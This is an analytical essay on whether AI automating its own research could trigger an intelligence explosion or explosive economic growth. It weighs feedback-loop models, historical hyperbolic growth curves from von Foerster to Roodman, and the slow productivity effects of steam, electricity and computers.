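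Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI researchers could get by with fewer chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers might also catch errors before a run begins, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or use methods that need little computing power.

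The opposing evidence comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how limited compute could stop better algorithms from raising capability. In their example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000, and raising algorithmic quality to a million leaves it there unless training compute also increases.

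In reply to this evidence, they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because those researchers expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply, researchers would have looked for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today. This is plausible, but the historical data cannot confirm it, because they come from a period when computing power kept growing.

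*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists data, along with computing power, as a constraint that could slow software progress. How much a shortage of data would slow it depends on whether better algorithms reduce the need for data or mostly consist of better data, which researchers dispute.

AI may also speed up only some parts of making a model. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if AI cuts the cost of that process to nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited speedup a "growth spurt". They expect the biggest gains where an improvement is easy to check, as when an AI system tries to make existing software run faster. By the same reasoning, AI could improve at an accelerating pace on narrow tasks that help with its own development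 while its usefulness to the wider economy grows at an ordinary pace.

### Feedback loops that strengthen each other

Holding computing power fixed isolates the software loop, but AI companies are expected to keep buying chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the loops together are strong enough to outweigh the difficulty of finding ideas.

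Feedback between sectors can make growth accelerate even when each sector would slow down on its own. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.7 per cent, and chips affect their own progress equally strongly. Alone, each sector's percentage growth rate falls, because its pace rises by less than its level. Now suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either sector also raises the pace of the other by 0.4 per cent. If both improve by 1 per cent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 per cent, so both growth rates increase. With more sectors, the same test uses a matrix of these percentages. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of feedback, is above 1 (it is 1.1 in this example).

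In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, produces a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The simulation assumes this automation rather than predicting it, so the six-year figure is not a forecast. The result does imply that an estimate showing the software feedback loop to be too weak on its own does not rule out a singularity.

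The loops that involve hardware may be more likely to accelerate, but they are slower. Forethought puts the probability that AI-designed chips would drive acceleration by themselves at about 65 per cent, and the probability for fully automated chip production at about 80 per cent. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The second figure is higher because, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which new ones are built, even without any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of advanced AI, similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

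Training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building chip factories takes years. People would therefore have much more warning of an acceleration that depends on factories than of one in software alone. The economic loop, in which better models lead to larger budgets, can operate within a single company before the whole economy grows. According to Cunningham and colleagues, those budgets currently come largely from investors rather than revenue, so this loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to achieve.

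### A rough calculation for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also apply the model to the present, when AI does only part of the research. Software progress sustains its own acceleration if the following product is greater than 1:

Return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from efficiency

The return to research is again λ ÷ β. The research gain from capability is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, and the capability gain from efficiency is the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1 per cent more efficient. All three are elasticities. The fully automated model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce, so the research gain multiplied by the capability gain is exactly 1. When people still do much of the work, researchers have to measure both gains.

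Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and the main research inputs each seem to have roughly tripled every year. They set the capability gain at 6.5, which they get by comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. This method treats better software as equivalent to more chips. At that value, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

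To sustain acceleration, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Almost no direct evidence shows what a point is worth, so this estimate uses a rough substitute. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56.

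Cunningham and colleagues present this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and note that engineers' productivity overstates the effect on research, which also needs computing power. Correcting for either would put AI further below the threshold. The survey appeared in the report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points are for different systems.

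The 9 per cent estimate could also understate the current benefit of each extra point, because it is an average and the benefit has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 17 per cent, enough to pass the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent estimate. If research inputs have grown faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

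The conclusion that the loop is still too weak may well be right, but the numbers do not justify much confidence in it, and they do not rule out AI crossing the threshold soon. The calculation is more useful for identifying what AI companies would need to publish, above all how much research effort each improvement in capability adds.

### How long each trip round the loop takes

All of these equations assume that improvement is continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a better AI system contributes only after someone has designed, trained and deployed it. Ord argues that this delay, called the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity.

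Suppose a system's gain in each period equals the square of its current capability, starting from 1. If improvement is continuous, capability follows the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1. If improvement comes in one step per period, capability is only 2 at t = 1, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, at t = 5, about 3.3 million. This stepwise growth is super-exponential, but every value is finite, as it must be whenever the generation time has a fixed minimum, however short.

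According to Ord's theorem, a mathematical singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains to add up to infinity. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If the generation time halves at every step, a constant gain per generation is enough to produce one.

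Solomonoff's example, with doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on, meets both conditions. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still finish after three years and nine months, but each later one takes another three months. After four years, computing speed is 32 times its starting value instead of infinite. It then grows exponentially, increasing sixteenfold every year.

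Whether such a minimum exists depends partly on how far training can be shortened. Forethought suggests that AI developers could use some of each gain in efficiency to make training faster. A thirtyfold improvement, for example, could allow a model ten times as large to train in a third of the time. It concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent one. Ord thinks each kind of loop will eventually reach a limit. Some loops, such as redesigning the software that surrounds a model, take only seconds, but they affect a small part of what makes AI good at research. He expects their gains to run out unless the model itself improves. His argument is stronger against progress becoming infinite than against years of faster progress, because training could become many times shorter before it reached any minimum.

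The shape of growth so far is also a weaker guide to later growth than the standard equation implies. If capability grew by 10, 20 and 30 per cent in three successive months, the pattern would suggest hyperbolic growth under Jones's equation. Yet if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would never become infinite, despite growing about 310-fold in the first year. Ord considers an elasticity above 1 today some evidence for an explosion, but later growth depends on how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall.

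In a path he considers quite plausible, AI capability first grows exponentially, at the speed human researchers can manage. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time approaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, then levels off as capability nears some limit. During the super-exponential phase, someone measuring AI progress would see the growth rate rise month after month, but could not tell from that alone whether the shortest possible generation would take a month or a day.

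## Population and output over the long run

Historians and demographers have estimated the world's population and economic output back to before the end of the last ice age. Several researchers fitted curves to these estimates and found that growth sped up as humanity grew. Some of their curves reach infinity in this century. If the curves describe history correctly, an explosion driven by AI would continue an old pattern, and Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence would be less justified.

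### The doomsday formula

The best-known of these curves appeared in the journal Science in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

Population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, population in the formula roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. It becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of about five and a half years. The exact day was evidently a joke, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The formula still fit the estimates well, with a typical difference of about 7 per cent.

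Von Foerster and his colleagues also had a reason to expect such a curve. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at getting what it needs from nature. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with population, and when they fitted the data, they found it almost exactly proportional to population.

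| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 billion | about 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. But population growth had been slowing since 1968, when it peaked at 2.1 per cent a year. It has since fallen by half, whereas growth in the formula rises from 1.7 per cent in 1968 to 3.7 per cent in 2000 and more than 12 per cent in 2019. Growth in the 1960s was so far above the formula's rate that the total population was still ahead in 1994 despite the slowdown.

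Growth slowed because birth rates fell. For most of history, better farming led to more surviving children. As countries grew richer, couples began to have fewer children although they could have fed more. Demographers call this change, from many births and many early deaths to few of either, the demographic transition. Von Foerster and his colleagues did not foresee it. They thought only deliberate control of family size could stop the population from growing toward infinity, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one proposal. In much of the world, birth rates fell without any such policy.

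### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer gave the feedback a firmer basis in economics in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. In his model, any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a plough. If everyone has the same chance of making a useful discovery, twice as many people will make twice as many discoveries, and all of them can use each one. For most of history, people also lived close to subsistence, so a gain in output fed more people instead of making each of them richer, and the extra people had more ideas. The result is hyperbolic growth of the kind von Foerster had found.

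Using estimates going back a million years, Kremer found that population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size until the last couple of centuries. He knew that this link fails once people are rich enough to prefer smaller families. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that he adjusted his model for this instead of speculating about infinity.

He also found a test that does not need precise ancient figures. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the largest of these regions should have had the most advanced technology by about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect them. The ranking matched Kremer's prediction, with Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is the best evidence for his mechanism,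 but it consists of only a handful of observations. The regions also differed in ways other than size, such as Eurasia having far more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate.

### Eras instead of a curve

The same history can look like a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised December 2000) fitted such a series to estimates of world output over two million years. He preferred output to population because wealth has recently grown faster than population. The choice matters little before about 1800, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence and the output figures are mostly population figures multiplied by a subsistence income.

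In the version Hanson preferred, history has three eras:

| Era | Output doubles every | Becomes the largest part of the economy | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Growth within each era is exponential, so all the acceleration comes from the transitions between eras. A new way of producing things starts too small to affect the total, but it grows faster than the rest of the economy and eventually dominates. A sector that makes up 1 per cent of an economy and doubles every year overtakes the rest in about seven years, even though its own growth rate stays constant.

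Hanson then asked how fast the world economy would grow in a fourth era if growth sped up as much as it had from hunting to farming, or from farming to industry. He estimated that it would double every one to two and a half weeks. This estimate rests on those two ratios, plus a third that compares hunting with the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such an era within a century.

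The evidence for the timing is weaker still. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when Hanson published the figures. His preferred version has output doubling every 6.3 years in the present era, but the world economy was taking about 15 years to double when he wrote. He attributed the gap to a slow transition from farming to industry that was still under way. If so, growth should have sped up after 2000, but output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he still forecast a new era within a century or so, with an economy that doubles every month or faster, but called the data on the earliest eras "pretty poor".

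Hanson's era-based model fits the data better than a single hyperbola. Its average error is less than 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for his best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, and with only 54 data points a more flexible curve will nearly always fit better.

### Twenty thousand simulated histories

Most people who fitted these curves treated wars and plagues as errors that push individual data points off a smooth line. A plague also affects what comes later, because it leaves fewer people to have ideas. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, allows for this with a type of mathematics that financial analysts use to price options. In simplified form, his equation is:

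Growth rate = s × (output)^B + constant + random shock

The exponent B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above 0, growth is super-exponential and, without shocks, output reaches infinity in finite time. Von Foerster and Kremer both found a value of about 1. Roodman puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, based on estimates of world output between 10,000 BC and 2019. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises the part of the growth rate that depends on its size by about 46 per cent.

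Roodman ran the fitted equation forward ten thousand times from 10,000 BC and ten thousand times from 2019. The paths that start in 10,000 BC vary enormously by chance. In a smaller set of twenty such paths, one economy explodes by 3000 BC and others have not done so by AD 5000. For paths that start from actual output in 2019, the median date of explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of plus or minus 16 years. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

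That last figure tells us almost nothing about the world because it assumes the equation is correct. Roodman's ranges allow for random shocks and for errors in estimating the equation's parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, which is far more likely than 1 in 10^69.

Roodman's own checks suggest that his equation is at least incomplete. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the equation to earlier data only and compared the simulated paths with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four most recent values, all since 1990, were low compared with the paths. If the equation were right, high and low results would be spread evenly and at random. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century probably broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and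 steadier than the equation implies. To return to his smooth curve by 2037, the world economy would have to grow about 11 per cent a year, from about $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion.

Still, Roodman shows that the equation, besides fitting well, follows from standard growth models once investment can improve technology as well as add machines. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

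Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, as Robert Solow did in the 1950s. Roodman argues that such models produce steady growth because their designers assumed it, so they are not evidence that steady growth will last. His alternative does not guarantee a boom either. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

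### How good are the ancient figures?

Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC, or 4 million people times $400 each per year. The population figure is an estimate. China and Rome held censuses in ancient times, but historians have to guess the populations of most other places and earlier periods from indirect evidence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used population figures, admitted half-jokingly that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

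The most detailed criticism of these series is in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Historians who make such estimates often rely on their own assumptions about how populations grow, so a curve that fits their numbers well may partly reflect those assumptions.

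Even if the figures are right, accelerating growth before industrialization is hard to establish. Garfinkel estimated Roodman's exponent B from population data up to 1700 and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, so the data are consistent with ordinary exponential growth.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a regression on noisy growth rates misses a simpler argument for acceleration. By the usual figures, population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, from 4 million to about 50 billion, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But this argument depends on the figure for AD 1. If that figure is too low and population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase before AD 1, to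 about 400 million, which is more than most historians would accept but not absurd. Christiano agreed that an error of this size was quite possible and that it would remove most of the evidence for acceleration between the start of farming and 1500.

All sides agree that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. He finds it easy to believe that each way of life had its own rate of growth. Nomadic foragers can't accumulate much capital, farming societies grew by clearing land and spreading crops as well as by inventing things, and industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Some of the population surge after 1500 may also have been a fluke, since it owed much to potatoes and maize from the Americas.

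Christiano replied that a story with several separate eras needs more assumptions than one in which growth accelerates at random times, and fits the relatively good data since 1500 badly. He also argued that if many causes drive growth and change at different times, the total should accelerate fairly smoothly. Garfinkel answered that the causes may trigger one another. He eventually called the two accounts "at least comparably plausible", which seems about right given how little the data can settle. *A note on historical economic growth*, which relies on the accelerating pattern for a wider argument about this century, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)".

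Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that these may all be over, but he denied that Garfinkel had ruled out a singularity. Much of Garfinkel's case is against a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, meaning a B of 1, whereas any B above 0 is enough for a singularity. A series of eras can also end in a singularity, as Solomonoff's ever shorter doublings do, if growth in each era is a hundred times as fast as in the last and every era lasts for the same number of doublings. The singularity claim therefore depends less on whether past growth accelerated smoothly or in steps than on whether the acceleration will resume.

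### Why growth stopped accelerating

Income per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with little change in the trend. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that growth per person in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years, although growth in world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years. Growth in world output can still speed up while poorer countries such as China catch up, but only until they have done so.

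Davidson explains both patterns with the demographic transition. As long as more output led to more people, the number of people who could have ideas rose faster and faster. After birth rates fell, extra output made people richer without adding to their numbers. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find, so the number of researchers must grow steadily just to keep growth constant. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that, on this view, it is no surprise that growth has not accelerated since 1880. Roodman is less satisfied, because American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while growth in income per person hardly changed. The rising share of people who do research may have made up the difference, but that share can't rise forever.

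Higher output stopped leading to more people because richer societies did not choose to have more children. AI could restore the link, since a richer society might well spend its extra output on chips to run more AI researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's summary of Davidson's report, standard growth models typically produce explosive growth if machines can replace human labour very effectively. Davidson defines "explosive" as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year.

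The argument assumes that AI can do nearly all the work people do, including research. It also assumes that companies and governments keep investing a large part of the gains in more AI, and that scarce inputs such as energy, land and minerals do not hold back growth. None of these assumptions comes from the historical record. In the past, when hungry people had more food, more of their children survived, without anyone having to decide to reinvest the gains.

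The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts follow trivially from their assumptions. Once AI replaces labour completely, output depends only on capital, which an economy can keep accumulating. The outcome then depends on an exponent, α, that measures how much output rises with capital. If α is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, and if it is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity.

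The objection to full automation is fair, because a model that assumes AI can do every job is not evidence that it ever will. The point about α is less convincing, because an α below 1 rules out lasting acceleration only if technology does not respond to investment. In Roodman's example it does respond, and output can accelerate even if α is 0.9, as long as new ideas do not become too much harder to find. Data on ancient populations cannot show whether that condition will hold for research done by AI.

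### Reading a date off the curve

The date at which a growth curve reaches infinity depends heavily on the period of history it is extrapolated from. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* made the same extrapolation from several periods and got dates centuries apart. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity around 2052 for both population and output, and interpreted it as a sign that growth would change in character by then.

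| Curve | History it covers | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | population, AD 1 to 1958 | November 2026 |
| Hanson's best hyperbola | output, 2 million BC to the 1990s | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette | population and output | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Roodman | output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047, give or take 16 years |
| AI Impacts | output, AD 1 to 500 | between 1700 and 2000 |
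| AI Impacts | output, AD 500 to 1000 | about 2100 |
| AI Impacts | output, AD 1300 to 1950 | late twentieth century |

The same population data can fit more than one doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust von Foerster's formula, notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the population record reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17.

Hyperbolic forecasts are also hard to refute, because the predicted date of infinite output keeps moving back if the growth rate stays constant. The time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. With Roodman's B of 0.55 and the 3.7 per cent a year at which world output grew between 2000 and 2019, that is about 50 years. If growth stays at 3.7 per cent for another decade, the same calculation will again give about 50 years. Only a rising growth rate would support the forecast, and the world economy's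 growth rate has not risen since the 1960s.

The curves also extend to growth rates far beyond any on record. World output has never grown by much more than 5 per cent a year for long, and at 30 per cent it would double in less than three years. Factories, power stations and laws might take longer than that to change, and no one can tell from data on an economy growing at 3 per cent how much they would slow growth.

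The long record is evidence against the idea that steady growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is normal. For most of the last 10,000 years, the economy took centuries to double, and a forecaster in 1700 who extrapolated from that experience would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Christiano thinks this history justifies only a "maybe, maybe not" about rapid acceleration in the coming decades, and that a better answer requires looking at what is happening in technology.

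## Steam, electricity and computers as precedents

Steam engines, electric motors and computers each spread far beyond the industries that first used them. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) gave three criteria for them. Many industries use the technology, it has a lot of room for improvement, and as it improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. They called this last property "innovational complementarities". Electric motors, for example, cut factories' energy bills and also let engineers design better factories.

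AI seems to meet all three criteria, and people draw opposite conclusions from that. Some argue that AI will reach nearly every job, as electricity reached nearly every factory and home, and will do so sooner because new technologies spread faster than old ones. Others argue that AI will take decades to change the economy, as steam and electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known statement of the second view, and it counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

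Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not show whether it will make change accelerate beyond control, because none of the criteria for the label concerns speed. The category is also broad. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) note that other economists had included lasers, the internet, the factory system and mass production, and worry that history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. The individual histories of steam, electricity and computers are more informative than the label they share.

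### Steam's late contribution

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to British growth using growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. The contribution of extra machinery is roughly the machinery's growth rate multiplied by its share of national income. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but income from steam engines was only about 0.4 per cent of national income, so the extra engines added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. Crafts then added the savings from cheaper steam power, did the same calculation for railways, and compared the totals with estimates for computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States.

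| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam therefore contributed almost nothing during the years usually called the Industrial Revolution. Its largest contribution began about 80 years after Watt's patent, and railways accounted for more than two-thirds of it. In the version published in 2004, Crafts dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt.

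The delay had several causes. Water power remained cheaper for many purposes, and steam did not match it as a source of power until 1830. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines became worthwhile for textile mills only from the 1840s, once boilers had improved. Engineers worked much harder on them after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell from 30 pounds before Watt to 12.5 with his engines, 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Efficiency therefore rose fifteenfold in about 150 years, doubling roughly every forty years.

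Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, the benefits that steam brought to other industries beyond the power they paid for. For example, an improved engine that delivered steadier power may have helped manufacturers concentrate in large cities. Crafts argues that spillovers were negligible before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards. If so, counting them would raise the peak without making it earlier. His method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested the money in something else.

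### Factories rebuilt around electric motors

Power companies opened their first central generating stations in the early 1880s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly another twenty years to reach 50 per cent. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one, electric motors made up about 78 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery (Devine, 1983).

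The larger productivity gains from electricity came when factories gave each machine its own motor. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners kept the shafts and used electric motors to turn sections of them, with each section driving a group of machines. Their old buildings and equipment still worked, so replacing them would not have paid. Once each machine had its own motor, the heavy overhead shafts were no longer needed. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with its machines in the order materials passed through them, and workers could alter one section without stopping the rest.

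The gains came late but were large. David and Wright report that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

David and Wright attribute the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to several changes that came together. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Electricity from regional power companies had also become much cheaper, and businesses were investing heavily in new plants.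 The forty-year wait between the first power stations and the surge thus depended on how long factories last, what electricity cost and what happened to wages, so there is no particular reason to expect the same wait for a different technology. For example, companies can replace software sooner than buildings, though changing how people work may take just as long.

### The computer paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in American business grew by only about 1.4 per cent a year from 1974 to 1990, although companies were buying more and more computers. David (1989) replied that people in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, or electric generators, but added that the analogy had many limitations if taken very literally. His 1990 paper noted that an observer in 1900 was about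 as distant in time from Edison's light bulb as its readers were from Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor.

Productivity growth then rose to about 2.4 per cent a year between 1996 and 2001, and information technology accounted for 1.8 percentage points of that. The rise supported David's argument, but only weakly, because he had not predicted a date and this was a single case. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper, defends the comparison against sceptics who thought the spread of electricity and the spread of computers had little in common.

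In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) questions whether there was ever a paradox and suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. He estimates that even before 1990, information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, which was half of the total and more than steam added at its peak. The gap with steam is partly due to statisticians adjusting computer prices for improvements in quality, but without that adjustment the figure for information technology would still be about 0.5.

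A technology that improves faster does not necessarily spread faster. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares electrification from 1894 to 1930 with information technology since 1971. The price of information technology fell much faster, but electricity spread more quickly and more evenly across industries. Productivity growth slowed at the start of both periods. This comparison weakens the case for inferring the speed of economic change from the speed at which AI models improve.

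Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer an explanation for such slowdowns. To benefit from a new technology, companies have to train people, redesign their work and develop new products. National statistics largely miss these investments because their results are less visible than a machine. Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around computers, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although those ten people are building something valuable. When the redesign is finished, all 100 employees return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity then rises by a third, although output is only 20 per cent above its original level. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

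Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investments related to computer hardware and software would put the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 per cent above the official figure. This is a large correction to the level, but spread over forty years it would add a modest amount to annual growth, less than 0.4 percentage points. The J-curve is a good reason not to treat flat productivity figures as proof that AI has no effect, but it does not make them a sign of a coming boom, because figures for a technology that never pays off would also be flat or falling at first. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need direct evidence that companies are making the hidden investments and that those investments work.

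### How long adoption takes

Steam, electricity and computers are three famous successes, so they may not be typical. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They inferred each adoption date from the shape of the growth in use, which tends to be steepest soon after adoption. In the 2008 version of the paper, which gives an average of 47 years, they discarded nearly a third of the estimates as implausible because those estimates put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

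Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopt newer technologies sooner. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average delay between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the internet. It supports the expectation that AI will spread quickly, though Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot continue forever.

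Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, and found an average wait of 41 years. The wait was more than a century for textile spindles and for steam and motor ships, 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But recent technologies do not all spread quickly, as solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37.

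Some of this variation depends on what the researchers counted. Fink and colleagues measure 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Phone companies could also add 4G to networks they already had. For electric cars, they count from a General Motors prototype from 1973, although electric cars were on the road before 1900. An earlier starting date would have made the wait much longer.

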